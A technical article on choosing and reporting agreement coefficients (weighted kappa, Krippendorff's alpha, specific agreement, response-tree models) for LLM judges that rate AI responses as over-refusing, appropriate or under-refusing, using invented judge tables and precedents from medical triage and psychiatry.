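On three codes, verdict-first kappa gives a different verdict a disagreement weight of 3 and an opposite error a weight of 1, so the opposite-error ratio a is 1/3. Its weights therefore lie between those of pass/fail kappa (a = 0) and unweighted kappa (a = 1). Verdict-first kappa is 0.87 for Judge X, which gets every verdict right but often reports the wrong error, and 0.21 for Judge Y, which gets 40 of 100 verdicts wrong. In the earlier table of signed codes with two opposite-error pairs, it is 0.41, close to the pass/fail kappa of 0.44 and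 far from the quadratic kappa of 0.10.

Each weight is the sum of three parts (severity, verdict and direction), so Do and De are too. An evaluator can therefore report how much each part contributes to Do and De, and see which part lowered the coefficient.

A value of 0.87 would greatly overstate Judge X's agreement if a developer planned to retrain a model on its labels. If correcting a model in the wrong direction does twice as much harm as leaving a fault alone, the surcharge for opposite errors should be 6. On three codes, a is then 6/3 = 2, which makes the coefficient equal to linear kappa. The matrix is therefore a starting point for one use of the ratings, and the surcharges should be changed for other uses.

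### Symmetric and asymmetric weights

The verdict-first matrix has two symmetries. Swapping over-refusal with under-refusal leaves every weight unchanged, and so does swapping the two raters.

An evaluator may have good reason to treat the two errors differently. If unsafe compliance is the more harmful error, the evaluator could double the weights between 0 and the positive codes, so that a disagreement between 0 and +1 has a weight of 6 while one between −1 and 0 still has a weight of 3. This weighting can be reasonable for any pair of raters.

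Weights that depend on which rater gave which code need a further justification. If two annotators have the same training and role, it makes no difference which of them passed a response and which gave it +2. Weighting those two cases differently would make the coefficient depend on which annotator the analyst listed first, so weights for interchangeable raters should be symmetric.

An LLM judge and a set of reference labels are not interchangeable. If the judge passes a response with a reference label of +2, harmful help goes unnoticed. If it gives +2 to a response with a reference label of 0, someone may have to reread a good response. A team that considers the missed failure twice as costly could use these weights:

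| Reference label | Judge's code | Symmetric weight | Asymmetric weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| +2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | +2 | 4 | 4 |

Cohen (1968) allowed for asymmetric weights and suggested that they make weighted kappa suitable for measuring validity, meaning how well ratings match a standard. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, agrees that such weights are technically usable but warns that they would be difficult to interpret.

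That warning applies mainly to agreement between raters of equal standing. When one set of ratings is the reference, κ = 1 − Do/De has a fairly direct meaning. Do is the average weight of the judge's errors per response, and De is what that average would be if the judge assigned the same codes at random. A kappa of 0.60 means that the judge's errors carry 40% as much weight as those of random ratings would.

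Krippendorff's alpha counts each pair of ratings in both orders, which averages the two asymmetric weights, so the analyst has to use kappa to keep them distinct. When choosing between two judges on the same responses, comparing observed disagreement (Do) is safer than comparing kappa. Expected disagreement (De) depends partly on how often each judge gives each rating, so a judge that tends to make the more heavily weighted error may have a higher De, and therefore a higher kappa for the same Do.

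### Triage-weighted kappa

Emergency medicine faced a similar problem. Nurses sort arriving patients into levels of urgency. Undertriage leaves a seriously ill patient waiting, while overtriage gives urgent attention to someone who could have waited. Researchers had usually measured agreement on these levels with linearly or quadratically weighted kappa.

Van der Wulp (2010), in *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, studied the Manchester Triage System, one of the standard schemes. Its consistency appeared "substantial", yet nurses put a considerable share of patients at the wrong level. Van der Wulp concluded that the existing weights gave too much credit for mistriage. On a five-level scale, a rating wrong by one level gets 75% of full credit with linear weights and 94% with quadratic weights, even if the error delays treatment for a heart attack.

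The remedy was triage-weighted kappa, which van der Wulp and van Stel (2009) presented in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*. Reliability fell when the weights reflected the severity of the error, and van der Wulp describes the reduction as substantial.

*Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014) reports how accurately nurses assigned urgency levels to written cases after a training programme. Their answers matched the manual's 77.5% of the time.

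| Weights | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| Unweighted | 0.72 |
| Triage-weighted | 0.79 |
| Linear | 0.84 |
| Quadratic | 0.92 |

Nurses misclassified 37.8% of the cases at level 2, the second most urgent, and 99.2% of those errors were undertriage, yet the quadratic kappa was 0.92. The researchers concluded that the usual weighted kappas were misleadingly high and hid clinically important errors. Triage weights gave a kappa of 0.79, removing most of the increase that quadratic weights had produced, but that figure still doesn't show that nearly all the errors at level 2 were in the same direction.

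Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, explains that the distribution of patients adds to the problem. Distance weights give the heaviest penalties to confusions between the most and least urgent patients, but these are rare because few patients belong at either extreme. The common one-level errors receive only small penalties.

Some triage researchers still prefer quadratic weights. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* (2026) compares a new triage tool with routine practice on a scale of red, yellow and green. It defends quadratic weights because moving a patient from red to yellow is less serious than moving them from red to green. This is a sound reason to penalize the two-step error more, but it doesn't show that the penalty should be four times as large, rather than twice or ten times. It also doesn't address whether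 moving a patient from red to yellow is no more serious than moving one from yellow to green.

Triage supports weighting disagreements by cost, but its weights do not transfer directly to refusals, because in triage a bigger distance between the assigned and correct levels usually means a worse error. The nearest equivalent to a pass line in triage is a boundary at which treatment changes. *An interrater reliability study on the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* treats the line between orange and yellow as such a boundary, because it separates unstable from stable patients, and examines errors across it separately from the overall kappa.

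### Cicchetti's weights for an "absent" category

A closer precedent comes from psychiatry, where Domenic Cicchetti proposed weights in 1976 for scales that begin with "absent" and continue through increasing degrees of "present", such as no symptom, a mild symptom and a severe one. Whether a patient has a symptom at all is a more basic disagreement than how severe it is, so Cicchetti made the step from absent to present larger than the steps between degrees.

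Each half of the signed coding has this structure, with 0 meaning no error. The verdict-first matrix is based on the same principle, but its first step away from 0 is even larger.

| Confusion | Linear | Cicchetti | Verdict-first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild and severe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent and mild | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Absent and severe | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Cicchetti's scheme has no weight for disagreements between opposite errors, because a symptom cannot be present in two contrary ways. A full two-sided scale needs that weight. An evaluator who calculates kappa separately for harmless and harmful prompts can use the scheme unchanged, because each class then has only one kind of error.

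### Krippendorff's polar difference function

Krippendorff's alpha comes with several ready-made difference functions, and one of them seems at first to be designed for this problem. The polar function is for scales with two opposite poles. Gwet gives its formula under the name "bipolar weights". For two ratings v and v′ on a scale that runs from min to max, the disagreement weight is

(v − v′)² / [(v + v′ − 2·min) · (2·max − v − v′)]

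The numerator is the quadratic weight. The denominator is twice the distance from the midpoint of the two ratings to one end of the scale, multiplied by twice the distance from that midpoint to the other end. This product is largest when the midpoint is at the centre of the scale, so a disagreement of a given size counts least there and most near the ends.

With the five codes renumbered from 1 to 5, so that 3 is the pass, the calculation is:

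- 1 against 2: 1 / (1 × 7) = 0.14
- 2 against 3: 1 / (3 × 5) = 0.07
- 1 against 3: 4 / (2 × 6) = 0.33
- 1 against 5: 16 / (4 × 4) = 1

The function gives its smallest weight to a disagreement between 2 and 3, where the raters give different verdicts. Confusing a severe over-refusal with a mild one gets twice the weight of passing a mild over-refusal. The function could suit a scale with clear extremes and a vague middle, such as one from "entirely bad" to "entirely good", but a refusal rubric needs its sharpest boundaries around the middle category.

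In the next table, a disagreement between −1 and 0 has a weight of 1 in every column, so that the schemes are comparable. It also includes Gwet's circular weights, which are for categories arranged in a loop, such as months of the year.

| Pair of ratings | Verdict-first | Quadratic | Polar | Circular |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 and −1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| −2 and 0 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
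| −1 and +1 | 0.3 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| −2 and +1 | 0.7 | 9 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| −2 and +2 | 0.3 | 16 | 15.0 | 1 |

Polar weights are close to quadratic weights but penalise disagreements about severity more. With three codes, their opposite-error ratio is 3, which is between the ratios for linear and quadratic kappa, so Judge Y still scores higher than Judge X (0.44 to 0.17).

Circular weights treat the scale as a loop, which makes −2 and +2 neighbours. But −1 and +1 remain far apart, and confusing a mild failure with a pass still gets one of the smallest disagreement weights. With three codes, every category is next to every other, so the result is unweighted kappa.

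An analyst could easily choose the polar function because of its name. Staudt's *Compute Krippendorff's Alpha*, a package for the statistical language R, lists a "bipolar" metric beside the nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio ones. The ratio metric has a different fault on signed codes. It divides by the sum of the two ratings, which is zero for −1 and +1, and Staudt warns that the function may then return no number.

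Krippendorff's ordinal function measures the distance between two categories by how many ratings fall between them. If most ratings are zeros, the step from −1 to 0 is therefore much larger than the step from −2 to −1, as a refusal rubric requires. But all the zeros also fall between −1 and +1, so opposite errors again get a larger weight. If the raters use the five codes for 5%, 10%, 70%, 10% and 5% of the responses, the weight for −1 against +1 is four times the weight for −1 against 0. Gwet also objects that these weights depend on the sample. The weight for a confusion shouldn't change because one batch of responses contained more failures than another.

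### Changing the chance term

Some analysts respond to odd kappa values by changing the coefficient instead of the weights. Two popular alternatives are the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, from 1981, and Gwet's AC1. Both use the same general formula as kappa but define chance agreement differently. Both can also be weighted, and the weighted version of AC1 is called AC2.

Kappa assumes that raters who guess would keep their own overall rates. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient assumes that they would use every category equally often, so chance agreement on q categories is 1/q. AC1 defines it as

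Σ π(1 − π) / (q − 1)

where π is the average share of ratings in a category and the sum runs over the categories. This is largest when the raters use all categories equally and falls towards zero as one category comes to dominate. Gwet reasons that at most a small part of real ratings are guesses, and that an uneven distribution is a sign of less guessing.

These assumptions give very different values for the pass/fail table from the beginning, with 90% passes. Chance agreement is 0.82 for kappa, 0.50 for Brennan–Prediger and 0.18 for AC1. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is 0.44, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient is 0.80, and AC1 is higher still.

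These higher values are less sensitive to an uneven mix of passes and failures, but they can make a poor judge look reliable. Suppose a judge passes all 100 responses, including the ten that the reference labels mark as failures. It agrees with the labels on 90, so its Brennan–Prediger coefficient is also 0.80. Its kappa is zero, which better reflects that it found none of the failures.

Neither alternative settles which weights to use. Gwet reanalysed ratings of 40 newspaper articles. Five observers had rated how strong each article made a political challenger appear, using a four-point scale.

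| Coefficient | Unweighted | Quadratic weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Changing the weights raised each coefficient by at least 0.28, whereas the coefficients within each column differ by at most 0.1. Chance terms matter more when one category dominates, as in the pass/fail table, but the problem of opposite errors remains whether or not one does.

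With three codes, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient treats all nine cells of the table as equally likely. Four cells pair a pass with a fail and have weight 1, and two pair opposite errors and have weight a, so expected disagreement is (4 + 2a)/9.

| Opposite-error ratio a | Kappa, Judge X | Kappa, Judge Y | Brennan–Prediger, Judge X | Brennan–Prediger, Judge Y |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (pass/fail) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
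| 1/3 (verdict-first) | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 1 (unweighted) | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 (linear) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 (polar) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 4 (quadratic) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The judges score equally on both coefficients when a = 2, and Judge Y scores higher when a is above 2. The same would be true of AC2. All three chance terms depend only on the weights and on how often each rater uses each category, and the two judges have identical rates, so the judge with less observed disagreement scores higher. Judge X's observed disagreement is 0.20a and Judge Y's is 0.40, which are equal when a = 2.

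Multiplying all the disagreement weights by the same number can change AC2, although it leaves kappa and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient unchanged. The usual convention is to divide every weight by the largest. With quadratic weights on five codes, this reduces the weight of −1 against 0 to 1/16, because a disagreement between the two end codes has a weight of 16 before the division. If ten responses in a hundred had the −1 against 0 disagreement and the rest had none, weighted agreement before any correction for chance would be 99.4% with quadratic weights and 92.5% with verdict-first weights.

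### Keeping the weights honest

Analysts who can choose any weights can choose the ones that make their judge look best, but they can also do this with the standard weights. For the Belgian nurses, kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 depending on which standard option was used. In *Beyond Training*, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.74, so a team that saw the results before choosing could have described its agreement as either "moderate" or "substantial".

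The main safeguard is to fix the weights in advance, as that study did. The team should also record how it will use the ratings and give a reason for each extra weight, such as "a missed failure affects the published pass rate, but a wrong direction does not". If the team runs a pilot, it should set the weights before calculating agreement on the pilot, so that it doesn't use the pilot to try out different weights.

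Confidence intervals don't remove the need to choose the weights before seeing the results. The formulas that Fleiss and colleagues derived account for the sampling of items under a given set of weights. If the analyst tries several weight matrices and picks the one that gives the highest agreement, the interval will be centred on a value that is too high.

Costs are rarely exact, so a single coefficient also looks more precise than it is. Reporting the coefficient for the chosen weights along with its range under other defensible weights is better. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (2023) similarly recommends reporting both linear and quadratic kappa when disagreements differ in importance.

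On a two-sided scale, that pair of coefficients covers the wrong range. Both treat an opposite error as at least twice as bad as a wrong verdict, so Judge Y appears to be at least as good as Judge X on either one. If the team thinks an opposite error is at most twice as bad, the range to report is from a = 0 to a = 2. Over that range, Judge X scores between 0.38 and 1.00 and Judge Y between 0.17 and 0.38, so Judge Y never scores higher.

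The point at which the order changes is often more useful than the range. Here a team only has to decide whether a wrong direction is more than twice as bad as a wrong verdict, not whether it is a third as bad or equally bad. People who can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above two.

If the team also publishes the full table of counts, a reader who believes that one leaked set of instructions does as much harm as ten needless refusals can change the weights to match and recalculate the coefficient.

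## Separate coefficients for verdict, direction and severity

Weighted kappa combines verdict, direction and severity into one number, whatever disagreement weights an evaluator chooses. The alternative is to report the three separately. Quadratic kappa is a useful starting point because the squared distance between two signed codes splits exactly into a severity part and a direction part.

### Splitting quadratic disagreement

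Let x and y be two raters' signed codes for the same response. Unless the codes lie on opposite sides of zero, (x − y)² = (|x| − |y|)². If they do, the distance is the sum of the severities, and

(x − y)² = (|x| + |y|)² = (|x| − |y|)² + 4|x||y|

For ratings of −2 and +1, this gives 9 = 1 + 8. The 1 comes from the one-point difference in severity, and the 8 comes from the raters reporting opposite errors.

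Each part's average over all responses is its contribution to the observed disagreement Do, and its average over the pairs of codes expected by chance is its contribution to the expected disagreement De. The invented table below compares another judge, Judge Z, with reference labels for 200 responses.

| | Judge Z: −2 | Judge Z: −1 | Judge Z: 0 | Judge Z: +1 | Judge Z: +2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
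| **Reference: −2** | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| **Reference: −1** | 4 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| **Reference: 0** | 2 | 10 | 104 | 4 | 0 | 120 |
| **Reference: +1** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| **Reference: +2** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 120 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

Each part has its own coefficient, 1 minus observed over expected disagreement.

| | Observed | Expected | Coefficient |
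|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severity part | 0.30 | 1.095 | 0.73 |
| Direction part | 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.70 | 1.655 | 0.58 |

Only eight of the 200 responses have codes of opposite sign, but they account for 57% of the quadratic disagreement. The four of these that pair −2 with +2 account for 46%. Someone who saw only the 0.58 might conclude that Judge Z is mediocre at everything.

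With three codes, the severity part is the share of pairs in which one rating is a pass and the other a fail, and the two coefficients are the V and R of the earlier formula. Judge X's observed disagreement of 0.80 comes entirely from direction, and Judge Y's 0.40 comes entirely from severity.

The split is a good way to diagnose a quadratic kappa a team has already calculated, but it isn't a full replacement. The severity part treats a disagreement between a pass and a mild error the same as one between a mild error and a severe one, so it doesn't show whether raters disagree on the verdict. The direction part shrinks when a judge passes more responses, whether or not the judge has become better at telling the two errors apart. Verdict and direction therefore need their own measures.

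### Agreement on the verdict

Pass/fail kappa merges all failing codes before comparing the raters. Judge Z's verdicts and the reference labels each include 80 fails, and they differ on 32 responses. Observed disagreement is 0.16, expected disagreement is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48, and kappa is 0.67.

A high correlation between scores cannot replace this figure. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge on answers to German law exams. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers, but kappa for whether an answer passed was 0.60. The average error was 10.8 points on a 100-point scale, enough to put many answers near the pass mark on the wrong side of it.

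The weakness of pass/fail kappa is that it ignores the direction and severity of errors. Judge X gets a perfect 1.00 even though it reports the wrong error half the time. Judge Z passes 16 responses that it should fail, 14 of which are only mild failures. Its pass/fail kappa would still be 0.67 if all 16 were severe.

### Agreement on direction

Direction has a clear meaning only where both raters report an error. The measure is

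direction agreement = (both over-refusal + both under-refusal) / (both fail)

64 responses fail under both Judge Z's labels and the reference labels. The two sets agree on over-refusal for 34 and on under-refusal for 22, so direction agreement is 56/64, or 87.5%. Within those 64 responses, both sets have 38 over-refusals and 26 under-refusals. Two raters guessing at those rates would disagree 48% of the time, which gives a direction kappa of 1 − 0.125/0.482 = 0.74.

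Direction agreement covers only the responses that both raters failed, and these may be the easy ones. Judge Y's direction agreement is 100%, but this excludes the 20 bad responses it passed, which might have been harder to classify. A judge that fails only blatant refusals and blatant leaks could also get a perfect score.

The set of responses that both raters failed can also be very small. In the first table of signed codes, it contains five responses, and the raters agreed on the direction of three. That is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 88%. For Judge Z, the interval is about 77% to 94%. Reporting "56 of 64" rather than a percentage alone lets readers see both problems. On a test where the prompt class already fixes the direction, there is no agreement on direction to measure.

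### Agreement on severity within one side

Once two raters agree on which error a response made, they can still disagree about how bad it was.

| Both raters report | Responses | Same severity | Severity kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Over-refusal | 34 | 26 | 0.53 |
| Under-refusal | 22 | 14 | 0.21 |

Distance weights are appropriate here because the ends of the scale are now mild and severe versions of the same error. They make no difference with two grades, but on a rubric with four grades of over-refusal, confusing the first with the fourth is a bigger disagreement than confusing the first with the second.

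This step reduces the sample size again. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss used simulations to find how many cases are needed for weighted kappa's usual standard error to be valid. The minimum was between 20 and 100, depending on the number of categories. Judge Z's 22 shared under-refusals are just above the bottom of that range, and even if the standard error is valid, it may still be large.

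An evaluator can enlarge the sample by keeping 0 as the lowest grade, as in the separate analysis of each prompt class. The coefficient then includes disagreements about the verdict, so it no longer measures severity alone.

### Specific agreement for each error

A developer may simply want to know whether a judge's over-refusal labels can be trusted. Specific agreement answers this for one category at a time:

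specific agreement = 2 × (responses that both raters put in the category) / (first rater's total + second rater's total)

Judge Z's value for over-refusal is 2 × 34 / (50 + 50) = 0.68. This means that a label picked at random from the 100 over-refusal labels has a 68% chance of matching the other rater's label for the same response. The value for under-refusal is 2 × 22 / (30 + 30) = 0.73, and the value for passes is 0.87.

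Machine-learning researchers know this formula as the F1 score, as Vanbelle and colleagues point out. They also show that raw agreement is an average of the specific agreements, weighted by how often the raters use each category. For Judge Z, 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.73 + 0.60 × 0.87 = 0.80. Where nearly all responses pass, raw agreement is therefore mostly agreement about passes. (A related measure, the Jaccard coefficient, counts each shared label once and would give 34/66 = 0.52 for over-refusal, so a report should state its formula.)

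Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990) proposed reporting specific agreement separately for positive and negative decisions, to explain why kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes that proposal but recommends a single index, the B-statistic. It divides the sum of the squared counts of agreement by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. For the pass/fail table with 85 shared passes and 5 shared fails, the B-statistic is 0.88 and kappa is 0.44.

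The B-statistic is stable when one category dominates, but, like the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, it is high for a judge that passes all 100 responses when ten should fail. That judge scores 90² / (90 × 100) = 0.90, slightly higher than two raters who agree on five failures. Specific agreement on failures is 0.50 for those two raters and zero for the judge.

Specific agreement isn't corrected for chance. If two raters use a category at rates p and q and assign it at random, its expected value is 2pq/(p + q). At equal rates this is just the rate itself, so guessing would give 0.25 for Judge Z's over-refusals and 0.15 for its under-refusals. If s is the share of responses that both raters put in the category, correcting for chance in the usual way gives

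[2s/(p + q) − 2pq/(p + q)] / [1 − 2pq/(p + q)] = 2(s − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

Cohen's kappa for each category against everything else is 0.57 for over-refusal and 0.69 for under-refusal. It contains the same information as specific agreement, but specific agreement is easier to explain to someone who has to act on the labels.

Neither version shows why a label had no match, so readers need the table for that. In Judge Z's table, 24 of the 32 unmatched over-refusal labels are paired with a pass and eight with an under-refusal.

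### What an average over dimensions hides

Some recent evaluations already report agreement separately for each quality they rate. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians wrote yes/no criteria for each conversation under seven dimensions. Three clinicians then independently checked 2,908 criteria on replies to 75 of the conversations.

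Their pooled kappa was 0.64, but the average of the seven separate kappas was 0.43. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures and is approximate because the shares of criteria met are rounded.

| Dimension | Criteria met | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Specific agreement, rarer answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actionable resources | 64% | 90% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
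| De-escalation | 45% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Compassionate engagement | 75% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Harmless response | 85% | 84% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Identification of distress | 75% | 75% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Disclaimers | 5% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Avoiding moralising | 90% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

Two of these dimensions resemble the two refusal errors. A reply that omits crisis resources gives too little help, and one that fails the "harmless response" criteria includes something it shouldn't. The clinicians agreed well on the first kind of failure and much less well on the second, a difference that isn't visible in the pooled 0.64.

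Part of the pooled kappa comes from mixing dimensions with very different pass rates, which raises kappa just as mixing prompt classes does. If each dimension had the same number of criteria, raters who knew only which dimension a criterion belonged to, and passed it at random at that dimension's usual rate, would reach a pooled kappa of about 0.32.

Rein and colleagues, however, attribute the lowest kappas, for disclaimers and moralising, mostly to the uneven mix of answers. They note that raw agreement on both is high and regard AC1 as the more faithful summary. The last column suggests that this interpretation is too generous. When one clinician judged that a reply failed a moralising criterion, a second clinician agreed only about 30% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The clinicians mostly agreed that replies didn't moralise, which is less useful for finding the ones that do.

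Separate values also show where to revise a rubric. Identification of distress had the lowest raw agreement. Rein and colleagues checked whether the clinicians disagreed more when users only hinted at their distress or when criteria did not quote the user's words, but neither explained the low agreement. The likely cause was that the instructions never specified whether a reply had to name the distress or could show recognition by acting on it. Adding a sentence to the instructions might fix this, but a team that saw only the 0.64 would have had no reason to look for the problem.

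### Rating the two errors on separate scales

All the measures so far start from a single signed code. In a more thorough redesign, raters give each response two ratings, one for over-refusal and one for under-refusal, each from 0 (none) to 2 (severe). A response passes if both ratings are zero.

| Response | Over-refusal | Under-refusal | Signed code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Appropriate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
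| Severe over-refusal only | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Mild under-refusal only | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Severe errors of both kinds | 2 | 2 | none fits |

The last row is the main reason to use two scales. They also turn some large disagreements into small ones. Suppose one rater sees a severe over-refusal and a mild under-refusal in the same response, and another sees the reverse. If the signed rubric has them record only the more serious error, their codes are −2 and +2. On two scales, they differ by one step on each.

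*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to chatbots' replies to users with psychosis. A reply can err by validating a delusion or by challenging it. The rubric covers these two errors in separate yes/no questions, alongside five others. Each asks whether the reply did something "at any point", so a reply that first validates the delusion and then disputes it gets a yes on both.

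Two people with no clinical training rated 64 replies on seven questions, with a kappa of 0.80 across all questions, and then settled their differences. The best of three LLM judges had a kappa of 0.75 against the resulting labels, but the judges' kappas on individual questions ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The best judge scored 1.00 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check. A majority vote of the three judges scored 0.97 on that question but only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the delusion. These values are uncertain because each question had only 64 replies.

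The main drawback of separate scales is that most ratings are zero. In Judge Z's table, 80% of the ratings on both scales would be zeros. If a model fails 10% of the time and makes only one kind of error in each failing response, the figure is 95%. Kappa on each scale then depends on very few responses, and raw agreement will be high even for a judge that rates every response zero. Specific agreement is not inflated in this way because its formula excludes shared zeros.

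Splitting existing signed codes into an over-refusal scale and an under-refusal scale gains less than asking raters for two ratings, because the split can't recover a second error that the rater never recorded. It does show which side has lower agreement. For any two signed codes, the linear distance |x − y| equals the sum of the distances on the two scales, so linear kappa on the signed code is an average of the two one-sided linear kappas, weighted by expected disagreement. For Judge Z, linear kappa is 0.58, and the one-sided values are 0.57 for over-refusal and 0.60 for under-refusal.

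Asking for both ratings also takes longer, so a team can first run a pilot to see how often both are above zero.

### Response-tree models

Another approach is to model how a rater arrives at a code. Response-tree models, also called IRTree models, treat a rating as the outcome of successive decisions. On an agree–disagree scale, these might be whether the person has an opinion, which way it leans and how strong it is. For signed codes, the decisions are whether there is an error, which of the two it is and how severe it is. Ulf Böckenholt published models of this kind in 2012, as did Paul De Boeck and Ivailo Partchev.

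| Signed code | Is there an error? | Is it an under-refusal? | Is it severe? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| −2 | yes | no | yes |
| −1 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | no | – | – |
| +1 | yes | yes | no |
| +2 | yes | yes | yes |

The dashes mark decisions the rater never reached, which the model treats as missing. The probability of a code is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If a rater has a 40% chance of failing a response, a 30% chance of calling a failure an under-refusal and a 50% chance of calling that under-refusal severe, the probability of +2 is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06.

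The analyst then fits an equation for each decision. In the first, the log odds that a rater fails a response might be the sum of two terms, one for how bad the response seems to raters in general and one for how strict that rater is. The equations for the second and third decisions have their own terms for responses and raters.

A low pass/fail kappa may mean that a judge is consistently stricter than people or that it is erratic, and the two problems call for different remedies. A tree model separates them by estimating strictness directly. It can also test whether a judge that fails too many responses exaggerates the severity of their errors, or whether the prompt's topic affects the verdict but not the direction. The model does not require every rater to have seen every response.

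The order of the decisions is an assumption. A rater might first notice that a response leaks something and only then decide whether the leak is bad enough to fail the response. The data may not show which order raters use.

Tree models also need a lot of data, because each decision has fewer ratings than the one before it. Judge Z's table contains 400 ratings, counting the reference labels. All 400 can be used to model the verdict, but only 160 can be used for direction and 60 for the severity of under-refusals. Judge Z itself called 30 responses under-refusals and ten of those severe, so the estimated share of severe ones is 33%, give or take about 17 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would require about 340 under-refusal labels from the judge, or about 2,300 responses if it kept labeling under-refusals at the same rate. Separating the effects of responses from the effects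 of raters also requires several ratings of each response. A tree model is therefore practical for a large annotation project, but not for checking one judge on a few hundred labels.

*Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) offers a simpler coefficient for nested decisions. Moons and Vandervieren developed it for maths exams in which markers tick feedback items, some of which become available only after others. The formula uses separate observed and chance agreement for each item and weights each item by how often markers could have ticked it, so that a rarely available item can't dominate the result.

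Applied to Judge Z, the calculation looks like this:

| Decision | Share of ratings that reach it | Observed agreement | Chance agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass or fail | 100% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Over- or under-refusal | 40% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Mild or severe over-refusal | 25% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Mild or severe under-refusal | 15% | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The combined kappa is a ratio of two sums over the rows. The numerator sums each row's share times its observed minus chance agreement, and the denominator sums each share times one minus chance agreement. With the four decisions given equal importance, kappa is 0.62. The verdict supplies 56% of the denominator, which suits a rubric whose main result is a pass rate. The formula can also weight the decisions by importance, but choosing those weights raises the same issues as choosing disagreement weights.

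### Too many numbers?

Having several coefficients makes selective reporting easier. Judge Z's kappas for verdict, direction and severity range from 0.21 to 0.74. A team promoting the judge could truthfully report "0.74 agreement with human labels" in its abstract and leave the other kappas to an appendix.

Separate coefficients also make judges harder to rank. Judge X is better on verdict and Judge Y is better on direction, so neither is better overall, but a project that can use only one judge still has to choose between them.

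The usual answer to both objections is to name one coefficient as primary before collecting the ratings, as Chang and colleagues did when they fixed their cutoffs for quadratic kappa in advance. Promoting a secondary coefficient after seeing the results would then contradict the team's own plan.

Nagl and colleagues report rank agreement, average error, pass/fail kappa and other measures, each for a stated question, but their primary criterion is whether the judge can stand in for a human reviewer. To pass, the judge has to do at least as well as half of the five reviewers, with an allowance for its lower cost. The main judge passed on answers written by people, where it did as well as three of the five, but failed on answers written by language models, where it did as well as none. A high average correlation would not have revealed that failure. Five reviewers are too few to confirm the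 pass, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers the judge matched runs from 15% to 95%.

A single coefficient may also produce an unreliable ranking. Rein and colleagues compared 455 panels of three LLM judges by pooled kappa and used the one that scored highest. When they left out the disclaimers dimension, on which the clinicians' kappa was only 0.27, that panel fell to 14th place, with a kappa of 0.672 compared with 0.674 for the new leader. The original ranking therefore made tiny differences look meaningful.

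Researchers also appear to report too few figures rather than too many. Shankar and Bangdiwala list several proposals, from the 1990s onwards, to publish supporting indices alongside kappa, and observe that researchers often don't.

A project that needs more than one kind of agreement can combine a primary coefficient with minimum values for the others. For example, a team might choose the judge with the highest pass/fail kappa among those with at least 90% direction agreement on 50 or more shared failures. This rule selects a single judge and prevents a high score on one measure from offsetting a serious weakness on another. A team planning to retrain a model would reject Judge X, whose direction agreement is 50%, and Judge Y, which shares only 20 failures with the reference labels. Judge Z shares enough failures (64), but its direction agreement of 87.5% is just below the minimum, so the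 team would have to improve the judge or have people check its directions.

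## A two-sided refusal rubric scored from start to finish

In an invented dataset, one model answers 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. A human reference and an LLM judge each code every response as −1, 0 or +1. Both use the same harmless and harmful labels for the prompts, so a failure is always −1 on a harmless prompt and +1 on a harmful one.

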